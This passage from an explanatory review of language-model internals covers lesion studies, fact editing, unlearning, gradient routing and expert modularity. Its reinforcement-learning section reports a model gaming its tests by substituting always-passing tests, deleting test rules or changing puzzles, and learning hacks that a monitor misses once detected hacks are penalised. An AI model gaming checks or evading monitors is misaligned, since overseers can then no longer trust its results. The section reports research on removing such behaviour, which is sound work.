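The clinical categories may also be wrong for language models. Roll and colleagues set weights to zero in individual layers of five models with about a billion parameters, then scored more than 100,000 responses for symptoms of aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4 percent of model responses and 10.9 percent of human ones. Meaning was unclear in 14.4 percent of model responses and 45.2 percent of human ones. Many symptoms tended to occur together in people, but few did in models. If damaged models don't have the human syndromes, failing to find separate parts for those syndromes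 is weak evidence against other kinds of modules.

Damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks had consistent but small differences in effect. MLP damage made responses vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to go off topic, while attention damage disproportionately affected word forms and fluency. Removing a component from a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms, so larger models may compensate better for local damage.

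### Neurons that many abilities need

Some units appear to matter for almost every ability. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, gave models four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. They looked for units among the most active on all four, and silenced more and more of them until the model failed. Their "keystone neurons" include single channels of the attention matrices as well as MLP neurons.

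Ji and colleagues identified 90 keystone units among the roughly 1.2 million in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Silencing them reduced accuracy to zero on all four kinds of benchmark, while silencing 90 random units made little difference. Searches with different prompts found largely the same keystone units.

The collapse doesn't show that these units store the model's knowledge. One benchmark was multiple-choice, where guessing would score well above zero, so the damaged model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell to zero on every benchmark, but it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose only from 15.7 to 19.5 on a sample of web pages.

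Attribution patching could easily miss keystone neurons. Their activations are high but vary little, so they would probably change little between two nearly identical prompts and receive low scores. Their exact values still matter, because replacing them with a constant average was as damaging as silencing them. A model could therefore use largely different neurons to choose answers in different domains and also depend on a small core that all domains share. Nobody has yet checked how many keystone neurons appear in the sets Han and colleagues found.

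### How close the domains come to labelled modules

The neurons for a domain such as physical reasoning are separable, but in all four domains, most of the top neurons are in the same middle-to-late layers. Language also has some in the early layers.

The list also has no natural cutoff, and damage becomes less selective as more of its neurons are lesioned. When Han and colleagues increased the lesion in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.1 to 5 percent of neurons, the average loss rose from 18 to 43 points in the targeted domain and from 2 to 17 points in other domains. Neurons at the top of the list serve mostly one domain, while those further down increasingly serve several.

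The domains fall furthest short of the condition that no other part does the same job. Replacing the top neurons with average values lowered performance on other tasks in the domain by only 2 to 8 points, so most of what those tasks need must be elsewhere or have a substitute. There is better evidence that the same neurons work across prompts, because lesions chosen with one task harmed others in the same domain. But two tasks in a domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons, so a domain's neurons look more like several overlapping sets than a single part with one job.

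These results provide little evidence about where models store facts. None of the 46 tasks is a standard test of factual recall, such as asking for a person's mother tongue. The scores also cover only the last token of the prompt, whereas much of the recall seems to happen earlier, at the tokens that name the subject.

### Interference as an explanation

Han and colleagues think that abilities use separate neurons because this reduces interference between computations that run at the same time. To predict the next word of a detective novel, for example, a model may need to narrow down the suspects, guess their motives and work out the path of a bullet. Separation would also help during training, because an update that improves arithmetic would be less likely to damage social reasoning. Brains may specialise partly to save energy, but that can't be the only reason for specialisation, because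 these models specialise even though nothing in their training penalised them for using more neurons.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Different tasks depend on different information, so their most influential neurons might differ even if training didn't favor using separate neurons for each task.

According to the theory of superposition, overlapping features interfere only when they are active together, so abilities that a model often needs at the same time should share the fewest neurons. Language fits this prediction, since it is involved in almost every text and its neurons overlapped least with those of other domains, but four domains are too few to establish a pattern. To test the prediction, researchers could train two identical small models on the same material, combining two abilities within each text for the first model and keeping them in separate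 texts for the second. If interference during processing drives separation, the first model should develop less overlap.

The explanation based on interference during learning instead predicts that further training on one task should damage other tasks more when they share more neurons with it, even among tasks equally similar to it in wording and difficulty. Comparing saved versions of a model from different stages of training could also show when the separation appears. Zhang and colleagues found that the functions of groups of neurons had largely settled after about 15 percent of training, while those of individual neurons took until about 75 percent.

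A stronger test of whether interference causes abilities to use separate neurons would be to penalise that separation during training and see whether the model learns more slowly or forgets more. If it did neither, interference would be an unlikely cause. Models deliberately trained to be modular offer the opposite comparison.

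## Editing: changing or deleting knowledge in trained weights

The experiments on recall changed activations while a model processed a single prompt. An edit changes the weights, so it affects every later prompt. Developers would like to use edits to correct or remove what a model has learned without retraining it. Researchers have also used edits as evidence of where facts are stored. If changing one layer makes the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, that may suggest the layer contained the fact.

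### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues based their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on causal tracing results that pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. ROME treats W₂, the second matrix of one MLP block, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector of all the block's neuron activations at the subject's last token, so it does not belong to a single neuron. The value is the vector that the block then adds to the residual stream.

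Let the columns of K be the keys for many subjects and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has made W₂, written W from here on, close to the matrix that minimises |WK − V|². To insert a new key k* with a new value v*, it keeps this error as small as possible while requiring that the new matrix Ŵ satisfy Ŵk* = v* exactly. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

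where C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The first bracket is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The second determines how much of that difference each input receives. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that many keys share, since a change along those would disturb many other subjects.

Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps. The editor first puts the subject after 50 short random openings and averages the neuron activations at the subject's last token, which gives k*. It then searches for a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it at that token. A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. Finally, the editor puts k* and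 v* into the formula to get the new matrix.

Suppose the block had only two neurons and two outputs, the first raising the score of "Seattle" and the second that of "Paris". Let W have the rows (4, 4) and (0, 0), and let C be the identity matrix. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), so its current value is (4, 0), and the editor wants (0, 4). The difference is (−4, 4), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 4) and (4, 0).

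| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Pike Place Market | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

The market's stored location is still Seattle because its key is at right angles to the edited one. In a real model, a rank-one update is confined to one layer, but it generally changes every entry of the edited matrix, about 10 million in GPT-2 XL, rather than just the weights of a few neurons.

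Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. They counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, in the original wording and in paraphrases, and how often it kept the right answer for neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
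| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues hardly worked. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, edits worked best on average at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also shown large average effects. They took this agreement as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

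### Later editing methods

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, by the same group, inserts thousands in one pass and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) explains that MEMIT minimises the sum of two errors, which measure how far the outputs for old keys move and how far the outputs for new keys are from their targets. The new facts therefore no longer have to fit exactly, and MEMIT can give up some accuracy on them to change the old outputs less.

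AlphaEdit, the subject of *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), restricts the update to directions that should leave other facts unchanged. The change Δ to the weights W must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys to protect, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. This protects only facts whose keys resemble those in K₀, and the more varied the protected keys are, the fewer directions remain for new facts.

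Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. *MEMOIR* (2025) adds a matrix of zeros beside the original weight matrix, with the same shape. Each edit writes to its own subset of columns, and the model activates those columns when a prompt is relevant to the edit. *EngramEdit* (2026) also stores updates in a separate conditional memory. Both methods can change a model's answers by writing to memory that held no knowledge before the edit.

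### Does tracing predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If a fact is stored where tracing finds the largest effect, editing that layer should work better for that fact than for facts that trace to other layers.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and expressed it as the share of the lost probability that came back. Many facts had their largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn and computed

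rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before the edit) / (1 − P before the edit)

where P is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability all the way to 1.

At layer 6, ROME's default layer for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also predicted the rewrite score by regression. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of its variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6 percent, and the two together 94.8 percent.

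These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so the 94.7 percent probably reflects little more than the poor results there. At the other layers, nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

The further experiments are stronger evidence because their results varied more. Hase and colleagues suspected tracing might be more useful for other kinds of edit, so they defined four alternatives to the usual task. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

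| Editing task | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | make it give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | make it answer "Spain" even when noise obscures the subject |

The experiments covered each task with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance in editing success on average, and the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 percent. Tracing was most informative for fact forcing with fine-tuning, the task most like tracing itself. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The results were similar for GPT-2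 XL, for a second dataset, for facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero.

The two studies are compatible. On average, tracing effects are large and edits work well in early-to-middle layers, but differences between facts in the size of the tracing effect barely predict differences in how well edits work. The depth of an edit still matters in newer models. *LSTMem* (2026) describes edits to Qwen3.5-2B confined to one of three bands of eight layers. Deeper edits made the new facts easier to recall but also disturbed unrelated facts more, and the middle band gave the best balance.

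Part of the weak relationship may come from tracing itself, because an unstable measurement cannot correlate strongly with anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. The demonstration covers only a few facts, but it makes the result of Hase and colleagues better evidence against using tracing to choose a layer than against any connection between storage and editing.

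### Why edits work in so many layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers add to the residual stream. In the two-output example, a block that adds (0, 4) doesn't change the (3, 0) added by an earlier block, but it gives "Paris" the higher score. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also find it surprising that a fact can enter at so many depths, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

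Hochman and colleagues found that a subject's vector must pass through several layers before the model can give the answer. They offer a different explanation for why an edit succeeds, which is that it may change one of these necessary steps, wherever the fact itself is stored. For example, suppose a layer turns the vector for "Space Needle" into a form that later layers can use to look up its city. Changing that layer's output could make the model answer "Paris" without altering the stored link to Seattle. One could test this by comparing edits to layers on and off a fact's path.

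Both explanations imply that the old fact may survive the edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found good evidence that it often does. They studied three models edited with ROME or MEMIT. For a given model and method, many different edits depended on a single set of weights, which made up between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the edited matrix. When they neutralised these weights, the model again preferred the original answer in 68 to 82 percent of edits that had not been used to choose the set. Because the set was chosen without these facts, it could not have contained them, so the original answers must have come from what the edits had left in place.

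Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits produce an unusually strong signal, which outweighs the original fact in later attention layers. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and gave the false answer 0.87 after a ROME edit. A signal that strong would explain how changing one layer can override several redundant routes to a fact. The explanation fits Llama 3.2 less well, because the corresponding probabilities were about 0.00002 and 0.0002, a much smaller effect relative to the variation between facts.

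In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit at one location in a model shows that the behaviour is stored there. They developed a way to find the best possible edit to the model's internal representations at a given location, and tried it at locations chosen at random. In their example, these edits could change the behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model, so a successful edit at the supposedly correct location would not have been strong evidence for that location.

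A successful edit therefore shows that changing the edited region can change the model's behaviour, which is the editable sense of localization. It doesn't show that the region held the knowledge before the edit, or that the region is unusual. To show that, a researcher would at least have to show that equally well-optimised edits of the same size fail elsewhere. ROME fails this test in GPT-J, because it worked at nearly every layer.

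### Interference between edits

The two landmarks in the worked example had keys at right angles. Suppose a third, the Smith Tower, has the key (0.6, 0.8). Its output is (5.6, 0) before any edit. Moving the Space Needle to Paris adds 0.6 × (−4, 4) to that output, making it (3.2, 2.4), so "Seattle" still has the higher score. Moving Pike Place Market to Paris as well adds 0.8 × (−4, 4), making the output (0, 5.6). "Paris" now has the higher score for the Smith Tower, although neither edit targeted it.

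Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the general rule for any number of successive ROME edits. The output for an unedited key kⱼ changes by

Σ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, with p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

where δᵢ is the change in value that edit i makes for its own subject. The coefficient p plays the part of 0.6 and 0.8 in the example. It is zero only if the two keys are at right angles after an adjustment for directions that many keys share. This is the interference of superposition again, here in the use of a weight matrix.

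Small overlaps can add up over many edits, as they do over many active features. With an overlap of 0.02, 200 edits would shift another fact's output by 4δ if all the shifts were in the same direction, but typically by only about 0.28δ if their directions were random. Hu and colleagues treat the growth as linear, which is closer to the first case.

They measured p for all pairs among 128 facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were near zero, but every layer of every model had exceptions. Within a family, the values were closer to zero in larger models, so editing one fact in a larger model should disturb fewer others.

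The most extreme case was in the first layer, where p for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95 in four models. Editing this layer to make French the native language of one would do the same to the other. Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to related knowledge, since both men were native Russian speakers. But p was also high in this layer for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", and for Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud. The names in each pair end alike, probably in the same token. The model has combined that token with earlier ones very little by the first layer, so the overlap may be in spelling more than in knowledge.

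According to Hu and colleagues, models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits with ROME or MEMIT. Holmov and colleagues measured the damage in another way, as perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher is worse:

| Model | Unedited | After one ROME edit, on average | After 1,000 MEMIT edits made together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.8 | 44.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
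| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.7 |

One bad edit can evidently do more harm than a thousand edits made in one pass. Some single ROME edits raised perplexity above one million. Those failures can't result from many edits accumulating, so overlapping keys are probably an important cause of failure but not the only one.

### Edits that do not carry over

Edited models often fail to draw the conclusions that follow from a new fact. A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also conclude that it was in France and no longer in Washington State, but a model edited to place it in Paris may not. Holmov and colleagues attribute this failure to original knowledge that survives the edit. If the edit only suppresses "Seattle" as an answer, everything else the model associates with the Space Needle's location remains.

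ROME's choice of key suggests another reason. The new value appears only when the neurons produce something close to k*, which normally requires the words "Space Needle" in the prompt. A question about the famous landmarks of Paris doesn't trigger it. Meng and colleagues found that each edit worked in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. Niu and colleagues also found that ROME edits failed to carry over to reversed relations and synonyms.

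An edit can also fail on the fact it was meant to change. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes "superficial editing," in which a model gives the new answer to ordinary questions but returns to the old one under certain prompts. The study traced these reversals partly to the subject's last token in earlier layers and partly to particular later-layer attention heads, which an edit to a single MLP block leaves unchanged.

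High scores on paraphrases don't rule out such failures, because the paraphrases in the standard tests are still sentences to complete. If a model uses partly different components for different question formats, as Elhelo and colleagues found, an edit fitted to sentence completion might not change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the same fact. Testing this would require asking about the fact in several formats after every edit.

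### Unlearning: deletion or suppression

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data, such as private information, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never trained on that data but is otherwise unchanged. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this but costs too much, so most methods adjust the finished model. Some train it to assign lower probability to the unwanted text, some train it to answer "I don't know", and some push its internal activations towards random targets. All of these methods work on models whose training was not designed to allow later removal, unlike the models in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026).

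A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, examined this with two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a range of methods. They classified the results by whether the original behaviour could return and whether other abilities suffered:

| | Other abilities survive | Other abilities collapse |
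|---|---|---|
| Original behaviour can return | common | common |
| Original behaviour cannot return | the goal, rarely reached | common |

Xu and colleagues found that a single removal request lowered a model's performance on the targeted material but hardly changed its internal representations, and the lost performance was usually easy to restore. Repeated requests often damaged the whole model, and even some of these collapses were reversible. In one case, the removal looked both permanent and well targeted. The researchers call it "seemingly" irreversible because no finite set of tests can show that knowledge will never return.

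Accuracy can be misleading because a small change near the output can alter a model's answers while leaving the features in earlier layers intact. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) similarly finds, using sparse autoencoders, that most of the methods it covers left the targeted information in intermediate layers even when tests of the output suggested success.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned the question into a number. Their method compares three versions of a model, one trained on everything, one that never trained on the targeted facts, and one that trained on them and then went through unlearning. They copied activations from the second version into the first, one layer at a time, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. A large fall means that the layer normally carries information that the second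 version lacks. They then did the same with activations from the unlearned version and computed, for each layer,

erasure = fall with the unlearned version / fall with the version that never knew

In one example, the two falls at layer 13 were 0.299 and 1.299, so the erasure there was only 0.23. The overall score is a weighted average over layers. It is 0 when the knowledge is intact and 1 when the knowledge is as absent as if the model had never trained on it.

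Lee and colleagues applied the score to 150 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. A value of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the facts from models that had not. For each of eight unlearning methods, the team chose the version with the best combined results on forgetting, privacy and general ability. Six of the eight scored below 0.77, and the lowest scored 0.25. The method with the highest score, 0.87, did very badly on separate tests of whether a model's outputs reveal that it trained on the data.

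The amount of erasure also depended on the type of question. In one model that had learned to say "I don't know", the score was 0.62 for yes/no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" affects deeper layers for yes/no questions because it contradicts the answer, but changes only the output for people's names because it is unrelated to them in meaning.

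The score would also count activations as erased if unlearning had only scrambled them. The facts came from a benchmark about invented authors, and the model had learned them in a short extra round of training. Knowledge that a model learns from many documents during its main training could be harder to remove.

Removal can also go too far. Someone who has never heard of a town will make an ordinary guess about its country, but a model trained to avoid the right answer may behave unlike any model that never learned it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares methods that train the model away from the answer with methods that restore its predictions on the targeted material to what they were before it learned that material. At equal levels of forgetting, the restored models were about twice as close as the others to a model retrained without the data. Restoration requires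 knowing how the model behaved before it learned the material, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but harder for knowledge acquired gradually during the main training.

Even completely deleting a fact might not make it unavailable. A model that had lost Angela Merkel's mother tongue could still infer it from where she grew up. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore treats a model's facts as a network and looks for a small set of supporting facts whose removal would block every such inference. This produced considerably deeper forgetting than removing the targeted fact alone. A model does not need to store a fact separately if it can infer it from others.

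## Training experiments: building models whose capabilities can be separated

Developers who want a model that doesn't know biology can try to remove that knowledge after training, but this often only suppresses it. They can instead decide before training which weights may learn biology, then delete those weights afterward. Several groups built models this way in 2025 and 2026. Their experiments show what is needed to make a capability removable, and their control conditions give some evidence about what ordinary training does.

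### Controlling which weights learn

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. Suppose a model's score for a biological fact is r + f, where r and f are two weights that start at 0, and the correct score is 1. If the error is (1 − r − f)², both weights have the same gradient and rise together until each reaches 0.5. Deleting f then leaves half the score. If the experimenter instead sets the gradient of r to zero, r stays at 0 and f rises to 1, so deleting f removes the whole score.

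Cloud and colleagues proposed this approach for language models in 2024 and called it gradient routing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. They then treated the training text in three ways:

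| Training text | While the model reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | all weights active | only the reserved ones, with all other gradients set to zero |
| Labelled as other subjects | reserved weights at zero | only the others |
| Unlabelled | all weights active | all |

The rest of the model learns to work without the reserved weights by training on the text labelled as being about other subjects. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

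The 2024 method blocked the gradients of activations instead of weights, and only in some layers. Blocking activation gradients also cuts off the error signal to earlier layers, which disturbs the training of weights that should learn normally. The method also still lets biology text change the matrices that attention and MLP blocks use to write to the residual stream.

### Removing biology from a small model

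Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and Earth and environment.

They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38 percent less compute. Removal succeeds if the penalty is high on biology and low on everything else.

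| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | about 95% | about 95% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter. It reduced performance on related subjects less than the strict filter did, but considerably more than the weak one.

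Both filters dropped whole articles, which is less precise than filtering individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge with a token filter, which damaged knowledge of biology less than a document filter did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token filter made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for the document filter. Masking might therefore have less of an advantage, or none, over a good token filter. But filtering produces no removable part, so a developer who also wants a version with the knowledge has to train a second model.

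Shilov and colleagues trained the finished models on biology again to check whether the biology knowledge was gone or only hidden. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, while a model that had gone through unlearning after training needed only 13 million.

However, the masked model had never learned biology well. Its penalty on the subject was already 85 percent before the deletion, so most of the apparent removal came from training. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text change the embeddings and the output matrices of the MLP blocks. Its penalty on biology was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after it. The reserved neurons in this version come closer to being a part that holds biology, although deleting them leaves more of the subject in the model.

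### Missing labels

Classifiers miss some of the text they should catch, and filtering leaves all of that text in the training data. To test how well masking handles such misses, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model after deletion was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage was smaller in larger models, but this model was the largest tested. Masking also made the model somewhat worse at English.

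The example with r and f suggests why so little leaks. Once f has reached 1, an unlabelled biology text produces no error, so r doesn't change. Consistent with this, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights. But the other weights still received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little leaks.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same advantage in larger models. In every layer, they added four small MLP modules beside the main MLP, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On virology text, the virology module always learned, while the rest of the model learned only about half the time. One training run could replace several filtered models, because the developer chooses which modules to switch on after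 training.

When all the labels were present, an 800-million-parameter model of this kind closely matched separately filtered models. When half the labels were missing, its loss on the removed subjects was as high as that of an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering, so filtering had removed less.

Roland and colleagues suggest that the figure for a removed subject is still 60 percent because, in small models, most of the improvement on any subject comes from general features of language, which the main MLP learns from other text. In tests with complete labels on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. They also warn that it may be impossible to separate a harmful ability from a useful one that relies on largely the same knowledge. They measured only loss, and did not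 test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Removing a habit learned through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. If the reward has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, and researchers call this reward hacking. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach the model to use hacks that the monitor misses.

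In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor to decide which weights learn, without changing the reward. They freeze the original model and add two sets of neurons to every MLP block, one to keep and one to discard. Both sets are active while the model attempts the tasks. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the discard set learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise both sets learn. The model also trains in a separate environment without loopholes, where only the keep set is active. After training, the researchers delete the discard set.

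The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to return both its solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or changing the puzzle. The monitor flagged only the substituted tests. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped substituting tests but learned to delete a rule in about 26 percent of attempts.

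With gradient routing, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts while both sets were active. Deleting the discard set brought the cheating rate close to zero, even for kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

The most informative control used the same two sets of neurons but let both learn from every attempt. After the researchers deleted one set, this model still cheated about 22 percent of the time. Deleting a set of neurons therefore removes the cheating only if something in training keeps the rest of the model from learning to cheat too.

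Ward and colleagues also tested the method on a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. At the largest scale, they used only supervised training, in which Qwen3-32B imitated a stronger model's transcripts, some of which contained cheating. After deletion, it never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to. All these experiments kept the model's original weights, so the deletion targeted habits from the new training, not what the model had learned before.

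### Whether experts are modules by default

The router in a mixture of experts is trained to improve predictions and to spread the work evenly across the experts, and neither objective requires the experts to specialize by subject.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Before running any ablation, they chose for each of six areas the 16 experts that the router favoured most on that area's text compared with other text. A group counted as a module only if removing it harmed its own area more than removing 16 random experts did, and harmed every other area at most a third as much as its own.

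Only the Arabic experts met these conditions under the stricter statistical rule. Removing them raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Among the other languages, perplexity rose most on English, by about half. The Spanish experts looked like a module on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles, removing them also harmed performance on Arabic. The mathematics experts looked separate when the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions. However, removing them lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, though the mathematics test had only 25 problems. Arabic may be a special case because its distinctive script gives the router an easy cue.

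Models also differ in how much they depend on experts used for every subject. Masking the 32 most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by only about 11 points. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that masking a "standing committee" of such experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite sharply reduced correct answers and often left the model with no answer.

### What experts specialize in

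In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in subjects such as biology. They also trained probes on single neurons for 58 concepts in 12 models. The best neuron in an expert usually identified a concept better than the best neuron in a dense model, especially when the expert's model used a small share of its experts per token. This comparison somewhat favours experts, because their probes used only tokens that the router had already sent to that expert, and the researchers could pick the best result from many experts.

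Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found less coherent experts. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert in the last layer they tested, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They then sorted features into about 50 topics by their descriptions. An expert's features covered 11.3 topics on average, compared with 16.6 for a random selection. An average of 11 topics is hard to reconcile with one domain per expert. But Lasy and colleagues' standard, that a specialist in one domain should cover a single topic, is too strict, because medicine alone could span several of the 50.

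They offer two explanations. Unrelated features are rarely active together, so they can share an expert with little interference, as in superposition. The training penalty for uneven workloads also pushes the router to spread text on one subject over many experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly concludes that we should not expect routing to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

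Specialization may be clearer among neurons than among experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six models by the size of their contribution to each layer's output and kept the top 6.25 percent for each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent. Neurons selected for only one domain clustered in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains. Switching off an expert would therefore rarely remove exactly one domain.

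Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in dense models, and the same doubt about shared formats applies. Multiple-choice and free-form texts on the same subject shared about 35 percent of their top neurons, compared with more than 60 percent for samples in the same format, averaged over several cut-offs.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Gradient routing during pretraining keeps knowledge out of most of the model from the beginning. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that the model had already learned. Their method, REX, has four steps.

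1. In every layer, it copies the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. The copies become new experts, and the originals get smaller weights.
2. Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the old ones and can't use the new ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. The researchers delete the new experts.
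4. They apply a short round of unlearning to what remains.

They measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. These are the results for biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% | 77.2% |
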